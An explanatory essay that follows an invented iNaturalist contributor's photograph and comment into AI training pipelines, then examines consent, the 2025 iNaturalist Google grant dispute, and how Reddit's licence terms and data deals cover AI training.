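# Training AI on Community Contributions: Consent, Licences, Opt-Outs and Deletion

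## How a contribution reaches an AI model

Much of the web consists of contributions, which are the comments, answers, photographs, identifications and other things that people post to shared platforms. Companies and researchers use this material to build AI systems, mostly by training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a set of data. Contributors often hear nothing about it beforehand. May a platform or an AI company train on people's contributions without asking them, and can the contributors withdraw them later?

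Ana, an invented contributor, photographs a chiffchaff, a small greenish bird, and posts the picture to iNaturalist, a site where people record wild organisms. She includes the date and place, which turn the picture into an "observation", the site's term for a record that someone saw an organism at a given place and time. She then adds a comment explaining that the bird's dark legs distinguish it from the willow warbler, whose legs are usually paler. The photograph, record and comment appear on screen as one post, but they can end up in different models controlled by different people.

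### Four routes

The shortest route is for a platform to train its own model on contributions, as iNaturalist does with the image classifier that suggests species names for new photographs. According to iNaturalist's November 2024 help page, *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species qualifies once the site has at least 100 photographs and 60 observations of it, and staff use no more than five photographs from any one observation. They hold some photographs back to test the finished model, so Ana's picture may end up in the training set, the test set or neither. For a common bird, she cannot find out which, as a user pointed out in a comment on iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa*.

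iNaturalist uses the location Ana recorded to train a second model, the Geomodel, which it introduced in September 2023. Given a location, the Geomodel returns the species most likely to occur there. iNaturalist trains it on observations and an elevation map, then uses its predictions to adjust the classifier's suggestions. Neither model uses Ana's comment, although iNaturalist wrote in June 2024 that it was interested in training models on images and identification remarks together.

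A platform can also send contributions directly to an outside model maker, in which case it knows who received a copy. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from third-party partners as one of three main sources, alongside the public internet and material from users, trainers and researchers. Some platforms charge AI companies for the data, while others exchange it for services. iRecord, a British recording site, sends openly licensed photographs from accepted records to Naturalis, a Dutch natural history institute, once a year. In return, according to Skinner and Hutchinson's *Image recognition in iRecord*, it gets a classifier whose output matches the UK's list of species names. If an expert corrects Ana's identification between transfers, the correction has to wait for the next training round. The terms of Wildlife Insights, a platform for camera-trap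 pictures, allow it to share contributors' data with third parties, including Google, for computer vision models that advance conservation technology.

Amazon hosts an open dataset with copies of iNaturalist photographs that carry a public licence, a standing permission for anyone to reuse a work under stated conditions. According to AWS's registry entry, *iNaturalist Licensed Observation Images*, new images arrive in real time and the accompanying data once a month. iNaturalist's documentation describes several sizes of each photograph and four tables, covering observations, observers, photographs and taxa (species and other biological groups). Ana's picture, sighting and account can all appear in the dataset, but it has no table for comments like hers.

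Open datasets are also combined into larger ones. iNaturalist passes many observations to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a clearinghouse for biodiversity records. For *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) gathered 222 million images from GBIF and three other providers, kept 214 million after cleaning, and trained a model on them to tell species apart. About 151 million of the images came from citizen science through GBIF. The team then put the data and the model online, so Ana's photograph could by now have been downloaded and shared again several times since she posted it.

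The last route is scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, which needs no agreement with the platform. The best-known collection of scraped pages is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a snapshot of billions of pages. OpenAI also lists web crawls among its sources, and says it excludes paywalled sites and opted-out content. Ana's comment is most likely to reach a model through scraping, because anyone can open the page it is on. A licence does not stop the copying, and iNaturalist tells its users that their choice of licence "does not technically prevent someone from using your content".

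### From copy to released model

After a contribution leaves the platform, every route involves similar steps: copying, filtering, training and release. Ana's comment, followed along the scraping route, is the best worked example because builders of open language models publish their methods in detail.

A comment is usually copied more than once. Common Crawl keeps the raw page, and other groups fetch what they need from its archive. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes finding Turkish pages through the archive's index and downloading only the relevant parts of each file to build a Turkish model. Many developers start from a ready-made dataset instead. Several popular datasets draw on the same archive, so one comment can appear in all of them. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports that removing duplicates from a combination of such datasets eliminated 11.6% of the tokens (a token is a word or a piece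 of one). *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model built from four public sources without this step, so the overlap remained. Repetition matters to Ana because it raises the chance of memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training data.

Developers first use software to extract the main text from the page and discard menus, footers and advertisements. If the software mistakes a comment thread for clutter, Ana's comment is lost at this step. Developers then apply rules about length, language, symbols and spam. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

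*CuraWeb* (2026) started with 184.9 billion documents, of which 41.4 billion were distinct. Further filtering left 6.4 billion, which is fewer than 4% of the original documents but about 15% of the distinct ones. Ana's contribution has better odds of surviving than the 4% figure suggests, because removing duplicates normally leaves one copy of each document.

A careful explanation also has an advantage at this stage. The Olmo developers scored the quality of web pages with a small classifier trained on examples of good text, including ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so community answers helped set the standard for ranking other pages. The developers then repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times in the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens.

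Some contributions enter a training dataset as a separate source. Reddit made up 2.9% of Dolma v1.6, an older open dataset, against 0.1% for Wikipedia and Wikibooks, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). Other contributions are rewritten first. For a later stage of training, the Olmo developers had another model, GPT-4o mini, turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9% of a 100-billion-token mix. If Ana had written her explanation on one of the chosen forums, a search of that mix for her sentences might find nothing, although the questions came from them. OpenAI also uses synthetic data, according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

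During training, software feeds the text through the model piece by piece, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a very large file of numbers, with no separate entry for Ana that someone could look up and delete. To release the model, the developer either publishes this file or keeps it on its own servers and sells access.

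| Stage | What exists afterwards | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | The comment, linked to Ana's account | The platform |
| Copying | The page as it stood on the day of the crawl | The crawler's operator and anyone who downloads the archive |
| Filtering | Extracted text in one or more datasets, sometimes a rewritten version | Each dataset's builder and, if the dataset is public, its downloaders |
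| Training | The weights, plus the dataset unless the developer deletes it | The model's developer |
| Release | Further copies of the weights, or access to them through a service | Every downloader, or the developer alone |

Earlier copies remain when later ones are made. The Olmo developers published their data mix, and *SwaFlow* (2026) reports another group's training runs on it. The published files marked some repeated passages for removal, in 14.3% of the web documents, but the second group left them in because the files did not explain how to apply the marks. Although those marks concerned duplicates rather than anyone's wishes, a request to remove Ana's comment would face the same difficulty, because it has an effect only if each later holder receives, understands and acts on it.

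Old models can also stay in use after newer ones are finished. iNaturalist (2026) announced in its July update that the classifier in its phone app had moved straight from version 2.20 to 2.30. Even a new release uses an older copy of the site's data. In the iNaturalist blog post *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, loarie (2026) noted that the version released on 7 January 2026 used data exported on 16 November 2025. A photograph that Ana deleted in December would still have been in that export.

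### Training from scratch, fine-tuning and retrieval

A developer can use a contribution in quite different ways, and both the permission the developer needs and the remedy open to Ana depend on how it is used.

Training from scratch builds a new model from the whole dataset. OpenAI has said that it trains each new generation of its foundation models from scratch on a new dataset. If Ana's comment is no longer in the collection when that dataset is put together, the next generation will be trained without it, but existing models will not change.

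Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. If Ana's comment is only in that dataset, the developer can fine-tune the earlier model again without it, which takes less computing than training a new model. This doesn't remove the comment's influence if it was also in the original training data, because the earlier model has already been trained on it.

iNaturalist's classifier shows how the two combine. In full training every weight may change. For its frequent updates the site switched to a relative of fine-tuning called transfer learning, in which, as iNaturalist (2022) explained, staff freeze most of the weights and train only the last layer, the part that turns visual features into species suggestions. The frozen part comes from a base model. Version 2.0 of that base took about nine months to train on 30 million photographs, and iNaturalist derived later releases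 from it using fresh exports. A photograph that Ana deletes will be missing from the next export. If it was among the 30 million, though, whatever small effect it had on the frozen weights carries over into every release built on that base. In February 2023 the site expected to move to a version 3.0 within a year. The January 2026 release was numbered 2.27, which suggests that the old base was still in service.

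In retrieval, software gives a finished model a stored text to read while it answers, without changing its weights. An assistant asked about chiffchaffs might fetch Ana's comment and base its reply on it, even if no developer had trained a model on her words. A photo search that iNaturalist launched in June 2024 works similarly. It let people search 10 million of the site's photographs by typing a description such as "a bird eating fruit", and it used a general-purpose model that, according to iNaturalist, had not been trained on the site's data. The remedy for retrieval is simple in principle, because deleting the stored copy ends the use. A contributor might also gladly permit a search tool that leads readers to her comment but object to training that lets a model answer without it.

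### Naming a species and writing about it

The type of model changes what is at stake for Ana. An image classifier has a fixed list of names and returns the most likely ones with a score for each. iRecord's app shows the top three. Contributions are used to test such models as well as to train them. Skinner and Hutchinson report that the right species came first for 83% of more than 6.2 million images, all from accepted records. Ana's photograph is one of a hundred or more training images for a single name. The classifier returns only names and scores, so nobody using it will see her picture.

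A language model can write an explanation of leg colour much like Ana's, occasionally in her own words and usually without her name. A reader who gets that explanation from a chatbot has less reason to visit the page where she wrote it. People who are glad to help train a classifier may feel differently about helping to train a language model, so their consent to the first should not be taken as consent to the second.

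### Five separate questions

Arguments about training AI on community contributions tend to mix several questions. In a thread on iNaturalist's forum, *Can I use iNaturalist AWS Open Data to train commercial AI model?*, a developer asked whether the copy hosted by Amazon was free to use for a commercial product. One user cited the site's terms of service, the contract between a platform and its users, which forbid commercial AI training. Another thought those terms covered only access through iNaturalist's own website and apps, so the licence on each image would determine whether the developer could use it. A third wrote that they did not consent. All three were ordinary users, not speaking for the site, and each was answering a different question. In an earlier thread started by Jakob, *Use of iNaturalist data to train AI / computer vision*, someone asked whether images are also removed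 from the training sets and the models if a contributor tightens their licence.

For Ana there are five questions, and a yes to one of them does not settle the next.

- Did she agree? This depends on what she knew and what choice she had when she posted.
- Did her contract allow it? She may have accepted terms that permit training without ever reading them, and a stranger who scrapes the page may have no contract with her at all.
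- Does copyright allow it? The question arises most clearly for the photograph and for the wording of her comment, less clearly for a bare date and place.
- Does data protection law allow it? Here the concern is information about Ana herself, such as her account name and where she was that morning.
- Can it be undone? The answer may be yes for the post, uncertain for the copies in other people's datasets, and different again for a model whose weights are already on thousands of phones.

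## What counts as consent

Ana's first question was whether she agreed, which depends on what counts as consent. Consent must be informed, so she has to know enough about a use to decide on it. It must be specific, so agreeing to one use doesn't commit her to others. It must be free, so she can refuse without serious consequences. It must also be revocable, so she can change her mind later. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) takes the first three conditions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and the fourth from a World Economic Forum report on better ways of asking for consent. The GDPR also requires an unambiguous act, such as ticking a box.

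People often mistake awareness, acceptance of terms or silence for consent. Ana may be aware that iNaturalist trains its classifier on members' photographs but hate the idea. She can accept the terms, usually with a click, without reading them. If she says nothing, it may be because she approves, has given up complaining or was never told, and the platform cannot tell which.

### The iNaturalist grant

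iNaturalist's members argued about consent at length in 2025. On 10 June the site announced a grant of $1.5 million from a generative AI programme at Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Generative AI produces new text or images, and staff wanted to use it to add explanations to the classifier's suggestions. According to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, the announcement implied that the new tool would build the explanations from members' comments.

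Some members first heard about the project through social media. They opened a forum thread, *What is this*, where someone soon posted Google's description of the project as "converting thousands of identification remarks into natural language explanations". Early in the discussion, one user wanted the feature to be opt-in at least, and another compared identifiers to visual artists, who want credit, consent and compensation from AI companies.

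Many of the complaints were about other issues, including the energy and water that large models consume and Google's record on climate and labour. Members also expected errors, because a remark about one dragonfly in one place can be wrong for the same species elsewhere. One member feared that confident automated text would seem more authoritative than the taxonomists who comment on the site, and would drive them away. Later in *What is this*, a professional insect taxonomist who identifies specimens on the site without pay asked whether experts would keep identifying specimens if software blended their words together and removed their names.

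Permission from every contributor would have met only some of these complaints. Someone who objects to the energy use of language models would still object if every identifier agreed. The critics also objected only to some uses of AI. One said in *What is this* that they opposed AI-written explanations but had never opposed the site's image recognition, in use since 2017. Other members liked the plan because it could spare experts from repeatedly making the same correction.

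Scott Loarie, iNaturalist's executive director, apologised for the poor communication in iNaturalist's *What is this*. He wrote that Google would get nothing in return except some of the glow of supporting the site, that the grant required only a demo, and that staff were listening to concerns, "e.g. making it opt-out". Some critics wanted more than an opt-out, which counts silence as consent. Scientific American reported further assurances that Google would get no special access to members' data and that iNaturalist would drop the demo if it proved unhelpful, compromised data quality or had an outsized environmental impact.

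Some members said they would delete their accounts, but nobody has shown how many did. One user in *What is this* blamed the announcement for a fall in monthly active users from 488,000 to 401,000. Another replied that the sharpest drop came on 5 June, before Google had named the recipients. A staff member attributed that drop mainly to a change in how the site counted activity. Numbers also fall every year after the spring recording events.

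### The argument that users had already agreed

Some members thought that iNaturalist already had all the permission it needed. One of them argued in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise* that the terms are all or nothing. In this member's view, the wording is broad on purpose because no platform can list every future use, and a member who cannot accept a use can delete their account.

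1. Ana accepted the terms of service.
2. The terms cover the use in question.
3. She knew what she was accepting.
4. She accepted it freely.
5. Therefore she consented to the use.

The first premise is true of Ana and iNaturalist, but not of everyone whose words are on the site. If she copied a paragraph from a field guide into her comment, the guide's author accepted nothing. One user raised this problem in *What is this*. A company that scrapes the page can't rely on the premise either.

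The second premise depends partly on contract law, which determines what a clause permits. But even if the clause is broad enough to cover AI, the more uses it covers, the less Ana can learn from it about any of them. Permission for "any purpose" includes both a language model and a greetings card, so she can't tell which to expect. Open-ended wording is useful to a platform because it names no particular use, but this also makes it poor evidence of specific consent.

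The third premise is false for most people. Kyi and colleagues report that very few users pay close attention to consent notices, which they blame on the notices' length, legal language and number. They add that some people, such as children or those shown a notice in a language they do not understand, cannot make an informed choice however carefully they read. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) cites earlier work which found that broad agreements such as terms of service cannot feasibly produce real consent either. A contract often binds people who never read it, but the premise was about what Ana knew.

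The difficulty is greater with older posts. If Ana wrote her comment in 2016, before the site introduced image recognition, even a careful reading of the terms would not have told her that software might one day write identification advice from it. Consent notices work in the moment, as Kyi and colleagues point out, but not for data a company already holds or for new uses it thinks of later.

People sometimes consent to things they cannot foresee in detail. Someone who lends a neighbour a car for a week need not know about every journey, but the loan does not extend to entering the car in a race. For old contributions, it matters whether the contributor would have recognised the new kind of use. A classifier that names birds from photographs is close to what Ana joined iNaturalist for. A tool on the same site that summarises identification tips is a harder case, and people who know the site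 well have disagreed about it. A general chatbot made by a company she has never dealt with is much further from her purpose. New terms alone do not fix this, because if Ana stopped visiting in 2018 and the platform rewrites its terms in 2026, she has neither accepted nor rejected them.

Whether she accepted freely depends a good deal on when she accepted. If she had refused on the day she joined, she would have lost the use of one website. Ten years later, she might lose a decade of records and contact with the people who comment on them. A member in *What is this* with over 3,600 observations and almost 24,000 identifications had considered leaving but would not abandon them before getting answers about privacy. Leaving also affects other people. During the exchange about all-or-nothing terms, someone warned that mass deletion would damage conversations and posts that referred to the deleted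 material.

The argument has no premise about withdrawal. On the all-or-nothing view, Ana cannot withdraw just one permission and keep her account. Even if every premise were true, what she gave would be closer to a permanent licence than to consent.

Another version of the argument relies on the public licence instead of the terms. In *What is this*, one user argued that people who freely share data consent to any use their chosen licence allows, including use by companies they dislike. Another user in *What is this* wanted a choice about generative AI but could not see why anyone with a permissive licence would block one particular partner. This version is stronger, at least if Ana chose the licence herself and understood it, because she should then expect strangers to reuse her photographs. But someone who chose a licence in 2016 so that scientists could use her pictures was probably not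 also making a decision about language models.

### Whether anyone needs to ask

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that consent is necessary, since most uses of other people's words do not require it. A birder who reads Ana's comment and remembers the leg colour does not have to ask her first, because she posted it on a public page for people to learn from.

For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts and used an existing Google model to find and summarise the 575,000 that described harms from AI. They acknowledge that neither public availability nor a permissive licence amounts to implicit consent. They used the posts anyway, on the ground that research ethics boards generally do not require review for public, pseudonymous data without identifying details. As precautions, they paraphrased the examples in the paper,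 published summaries instead of the posts, and used a model service that guarantees not to train on what customers send it.

That seems a more honest position than claiming that everyone who posts in public has agreed. Because Ana's comment was public, she cannot complain that someone revealed a secret, but she can still care about who builds what from it and whether they credit her. The example of the birder who learned from her doesn't help much here, since he may well thank her or pass on a correction.

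The next argument is that one post makes no difference, and the arithmetic supports it. A 60-token comment would be about one part in a hundred billion of the final Olmo 3 training mix, which has 5.93 trillion tokens. But nearly every other comment is just as small, and the developer wants them collectively. Kyi and colleagues similarly argue that the effects of data collection seem small until someone combines the data. The developer also loses almost nothing by leaving Ana's comment out, so it has little reason to override her refusal.

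One person can matter a great deal in smaller collections. A user in *What is this* gave the example of *Euphorbia duckei*, a plant with only three records in GBIF, the biodiversity clearinghouse. Two came from a single iNaturalist observer and suggested that the plant is semi-aquatic.

A third defence appeals to the common good. It works best for iNaturalist's own tools, since Ana uses the classifier that photographs like hers helped to train, and beginners would gain from good explanations. One member asked the critics what removing their contributions would do for science. The defence works less well for a commercial developer that scrapes the site and gives Ana only what it sells to everyone else. Members also disagreed about whether AI-written explanations were a benefit. If iNaturalist decides that they are and cites the benefit as its reason for not asking, it has answered that question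 on the members' behalf. Where a project plainly helps its contributors, they are likely to say yes, so asking them should be no great obstacle.

Finally, asking millions of people is nearly impossible for a scraper, which has no way of contacting most of the authors, some of whom are dead. A platform, however, can ask every member who logs in and leave out the contributions of anyone who does not agree. This could skew the training data, because people who agree may differ from people who refuse or never reply. If most specialists in a group of flies refused, for example, the model would be weakest on those flies, where it most needed the specialists' contributions. These problems may be a reason to look for a justification other than consent, but the difficulty of asking Ana does not mean that she agreed.

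### From information to influence

A yes-or-no question also gives a contributor little influence over what she is agreeing to. Ajmani and colleagues place consent in the middle of a ladder adapted from Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks civic processes by how much power they give citizens. On the lowest rung, people have enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part. On the next, consent, they can agree or refuse without coercion. At the top is agency, where people can shape both their own participation and what comes of it, such as a dataset or a tool. The authors hold that each rung requires the ones below it.

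They are concerned with people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one, as Ana does once a scraper has copied her comment. They interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They then identified three types. The "reluctant data contributor", which is closest to Ana's case, supplies material to AI systems, often through practices that never involved consent. The "unsupported activist" campaigns for change. The "well-intentioned practitioner" works inside a project and tries to arrange meaningful participation, but consent is hard to obtain on a very large scale.

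Interviews with three people in each role can show what an experience is like, but not how common it is. The authors recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with strong views about AI are easy to find. One interviewee had become an activist after a frustrating period as a data worker. A contributor who rarely thinks about AI, or who is pleased to help train it, was unlikely to be recruited. The authors report that they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop adding new themes, but that can only hold for the kind of people they recruited. The ladder is a proposal about what participation ought to involve, so readers can judge it without relying on the interviews.

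### Consent by assembly

If individual consent is hard to get, a group might give it instead. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used for questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Organisers randomly select a panel from the people affected by a use of data, so that it resembles the wider group in traits such as age, income and education. The panel hears from interested parties, deliberates, and decides whether to consent and on what conditions. Its decision applies to the whole group. Generative AI training is one of their two worked examples, because developers usually want data that people posted long ago for other reasons.

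On iNaturalist, a panel of 60 members might spend a few weekends hearing from staff, taxonomists and a model developer. It might then allow software to summarise identification remarks if every summary linked to its sources, but refuse to let outside companies train on the remarks. Such a panel could be far better informed than people who click through a notice, and it could negotiate, which Ana cannot do alone.

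The proposal is speculative design, meant to prepare for later experiments, and no one has yet tried it for AI training. It cites a study in which participants negotiated shared privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in a little over three minutes on average. This is an encouraging sign that people are ready to compromise, but agreeing on a shared preference is very different from deciding for millions of strangers.

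Another objection, this one of principle, is that a group cannot waive a member's refusal. Consent matters because it leaves a decision with the person it concerns. If Ana says no and 60 other members say yes on her behalf, she has still refused. Citizens' assemblies avoid this problem because they advise governments, whose laws bind people whether or not they consent. A consent assembly has no such authority, so even a fair and well-considered decision would not count as Ana's consent.

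The assembly could answer this objection by setting the default and the conditions while each member keeps the right to refuse. For anyone who says nothing, this is still an opt-out, although a better designed one than a company would write alone. An assembly might be more useful where individuals cannot decide separately. For example, a thread in which three people argue over Ana's bird belongs to all of them, so if one wants it in a dataset and another does not, somebody has to make a rule.

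The choice of panel would be contentious too. According to figures in Scientific American, about one in nine iNaturalist users helps to identify other people's finds. A random panel of 60 users would include about seven of these identifiers, although iNaturalist wanted to summarise their remarks. A panel made up only of people who write remarks would leave out the observers whose pictures the remarks are about.

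### The trial of December 2025

iNaturalist chose to ask individuals. In its account of the project, iNaturalist (2025) explained on 15 October that staff had first experimented with their own remarks and then approached a small number of experienced identifiers. The demo opened on 3 December with remarks and comments from 32 people, 28 of them community members and four of them staff.

Those 32 people had written 1,269,580 remarks and comments by 19 November. Staff removed the very short ones and kept only those on observations identified to species or subspecies. They also excluded some species, such as humans, cats and dogs. A second filter removed everything under ten words, leaving 182,287. Staff then dropped any species with fewer than 50 remarks or fewer than three authors, which left 44,049 remarks on 173 species. The demo showed the top 150. The photographs came from the same 32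 people.

Asking contributors for permission is practical when a small number of them write much of the useful material. The starting figure works out at roughly 40,000 remarks per person, so a few dozen conversations were enough to get permission for more than a million pieces of text. Few platforms have contributors this prolific, and a developer that wants the whole web could not do the same.

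iNaturalist trained no model for the demo. Staff used an existing Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn the remarks into short summaries. Each species had between three and seven of these, in four languages, with links to the comments behind them, as loarie (the director's username) wrote in the launch post. The demo was separate from the rest of the site.

Consent to training would not cover summarising. A summary is easier to undo than training because, as with retrieval, staff could take out a remark and have the summary rewritten. But it exposes the contributor more. Training mixes Ana's comment with billions of others, whereas a summary restates it on a page about chiffchaffs, perhaps wrongly, and links to her as a source. She could reasonably accept either use and refuse the other. She might also want to know whether the company that runs the model may keep her text, so the guarantee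 Rowe and colleagues obtained from their provider was worth having.

Even members who followed the project closely confused the two uses. One who defended the demo in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise* as strictly opt-in described it as "trained off 30 identifiers who volunteered". A request for consent has to explain this difference in plain words for people to give an informed answer.

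The volunteers' consent met the conditions set out earlier much better than a click on the terms would have. iNaturalist told them what it wanted to do and involved them in judging the results, and members who stayed out kept their accounts and records. Withdrawal was probably slow, because the summaries did not update automatically and a volunteer who changed their mind would have had to wait for staff to revise them.

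The results also showed that a comment can mislead when it is separated from the observation it was written for. A contributor to the early experiments told the forum about his comments on the common garter snake. He mostly identifies it on the Californian coast, where it has a red head, and some of his comments did not fit the differently coloured snakes of the east coast. After the launch, a user relied on the demo's advice to identify a ladybird, *Hippodamia convergens*, by the converging lines behind its head, and then discovered that two related species can have them too. The source comments had mostly compared it with a different genus. An identifier who agrees to summaries is therefore agreeing to have advice about one animal presented as advice about a species. Summaries can also improve on their sources, however, and the site's leading identifier of *Lucilia* blowflies in the Americas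 found them clearer than the original comments.

Another member asked iNaturalist to confirm that the project would remain opt-in if it grew, but the plan changed early in 2026. In iNaturalist's *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction*, a post edited on 10 February, staff wrote that they would spend the first half of the year on a search system for existing remarks, "without summarizing or altering what identifiers have shared". iNaturalist's *New search and sort tool for identifying* describes the resulting tool, Identification Tips. Members nominate helpful remarks for a tab on each species page and vote on them, and every remark links back to the observation it came from. The tool was available by the June 2026 monthly update (iNaturalist, 2026), under which a user thanked staff for it.

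Several critics had proposed something close to this a year earlier, when they asked for help finding experts' comments but did not want AI-written versions of them. Staff attributed the change to what they had learned from the demo, so it is hard to say how much the protest contributed. If it did contribute, that counts against the strict order of the ladder that Ajmani and colleagues describe, because people who had not been asked for consent still helped shape the outcome.

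The new tool raises a smaller question of consent, because any member can nominate Ana's comment about leg colour, and it may then appear on the chiffchaff page without her putting it forward. Few contributors are likely to object, since the comment would still be in her own words, on the site where she posted it, and helping people to identify birds, which is close to her original purpose. In the February post, staff also mentioned a plan to test photo tips later in 2026, using data from comments and remarks, but did not say whether they would ask the people who wrote them first.

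## What a platform's terms of service allow

Ana's click on the terms made a contract, even though it may be poor evidence of consent. Suppose she also posts her comment about leg colour to a bird forum on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums. Under Reddit's user agreement, she keeps any copyright she has in her words and gives Reddit a licence, or permission, to use them. Most large platforms use this arrangement. It gives them nearly everything an owner would have, except the right to sue for copyright infringement, which in the United States only the owner or an exclusive licensee has.

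### The words of the licence

*Reddit sells your posts to train AI*, a post by Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, quotes the licence in the version of Reddit's user agreement in force since 1 July 2026, which consists of a list of adjectives followed by a list of verbs.

| Word | Effect on Ana's comment |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | Reddit can use it in any country |
| Royalty-free | Reddit owes her nothing, however much it earns |
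| Perpetual | The permission has no end date |
| Irrevocable | She cannot withdraw the permission, even if she deletes the comment |
| Non-exclusive | She can publish the same words elsewhere and license them to anyone |
| Transferable | Reddit can hand its licence to another company, such as a buyer of the site |
| Sublicensable | Reddit can permit others to do what it may do itself |

Reddit's rights under the licence include the rights to "use", "copy", "modify" and "distribute" Ana's comment. The right to distribute allows Reddit to send the comment to an AI company. Because the licence is also "sublicensable", Reddit can authorise that company to make the further copies that training requires. Without the right to sublicense, Reddit could still train its own model on the comment, but it would struggle to sell anyone else the right to do so.

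Under the agreement, the licence also "includes the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models". That wording makes it hard to dispute that the contract covers training on a comment posted today. Ana can't tell from it which companies will do the training or what they will build.

Even a licence this broad covers only the rights Ana could grant, so neither Reddit nor a company that buys access from it gets any rights in a passage she copied from someone else.

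Other companies use vaguer wording. HubSpot, a marketing software firm, says it may use the information it collects "to help us improve our products and services", according to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms. A discussion site with a clause like this could probably train a model on its users' posts to improve its own search. Selling the posts to a chatbot company is harder to justify under the clause, because the sale improves another company's product. The site might argue that the income would pay for improvements to its own services, but that argument would permit any sale.

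A platform can take a narrower licence. According to Somantix Ledger, which tracks changes to terms, ComfyUI, a tool for generating images, limits its hosting licence to what is "necessary to operate the Services". Under such a clause, a discussion site could store Ana's comment, back it up and show it to readers. It might also train a spam filter on the comment, since an open forum can hardly run without one. It would struggle to argue that selling the comment to Google was necessary. A platform can also allow sharing for a named purpose, as Wildlife Insights does with conservation technology.

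### Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI

Reddit has used its right to sublicense. In February 2024 The Verge's *Reddit has a new AI training deal to sell user content*, citing Bloomberg, reported a deal worth about $60 million a year with an unnamed AI company. The company was Google. According to BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts*, the deal gave Google access to Reddit's Data API, which lets software request posts in a structured form. Google could use the posts in its search engine and for AI training. OpenAI gained access to the same API in May 2024, for a price that neither company published.

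When Reddit filed to go public in early 2024, it told investors that the data licensing agreements it had signed that January were worth $203 million in total and would last two to three years. They would therefore expire between January 2026 and January 2027. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Reddit was already seeking a new agreement with Google, and wanted payments that would rise as its posts became more valuable to AI answers.

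The money goes to Reddit. Because the licence is royalty-free, the people who wrote the posts have no contractual claim to a share. Split equally among the roughly 73 million daily users Reddit had at the end of 2023, $60 million a year would come to about 80 cents each. Paying the most prolific and helpful contributors more would be fairer, but for most people the payment would still matter less than whether they had a choice.

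Google could read most of these posts without paying. A licence gives it a reliable supply and protection from a lawsuit by Reddit, so the price Reddit can charge depends partly on whether Reddit can stop companies from taking the posts without one.

### When new terms reach old posts

Reddit's agreement with Google came before the sentence about AI training. Reddit disclosed in its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, filed under a Californian law on social media, that it had added "an example" to the section on users' content to show the scope of the licence. The example was almost certainly the training sentence, because it came from Reddit's Public Content Policy, and the training sentence referred to that policy when Dr_Jeff (2026) recorded it in May 2026 in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, written for a site that reviews terms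 of service.

The word "example" helps Reddit because an example illustrates a permission that already exists. If Reddit is right, a comment Ana posted in 2016 was always available for training. She had let Reddit copy and sublicense her words, and training involves copying.

American courts have faced similar questions when a new technology arrived after a licence was agreed. In 1988 a federal appeals court held in *Cohen v. Paramount* that permission to show a film containing a song on television did not cover selling the film on videocassette. In 1998 another appeals court, in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney*, read a licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture as broad enough to include home video. Both courts looked closely at the wording of the licence, and the wording of Reddit's is very broad. Ana's best reply is that Stravinsky was a professional composer agreeing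 to the use of a single work, while she accepted a standard form she had no chance to change.

If the old licence did not cover training, Reddit would need new permission. Platforms usually reserve the right to change their terms and treat continued use as acceptance. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking whether a contract has changed. An email or a notice at login makes new terms much easier to enforce, at least against people who keep using the site afterwards.

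A platform that changes its terms has a much weaker case against people who left before the change than against those who stayed, since those who left have done nothing that a court could call acceptance. The wording of Reddit's licence may also help them, because users grant it when their content "is created with or submitted to" the site. This can naturally be read to mean that each post is covered by the licence in force when its author submitted it. Reddit could answer that anyone who accepts a new agreement accepts it for everything in their account, but that argument would not apply to people who left without accepting it.

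The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms gives European consumers another argument. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a business change a contract on its own without a valid reason stated in the contract. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, so a platform would have to defend its power to change the terms as well as the notice it gave.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned in a February 2024 post that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it began sharing people's data or using it for AI training and told them only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms. The post cited an earlier case against Gateway Learning, an education company that had promised not to share customers' information, rented it to marketers and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. A month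 later, Reddit disclosed that FTC staff were looking into its sale and licensing of users' content for AI training.

The post was guidance and created no new law. In October 2025 Wired reported that the agency, under new leadership, had removed several posts about AI from that period. The statute behind the warning, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, and the Gateway settlement do not depend on any post. They may not help Ana much, though, because Gateway had broken an explicit promise about private information, whereas she published her comment under terms that already gave Reddit broad rights. Her case would be much stronger against a platform that had once promised never to sell users' posts.

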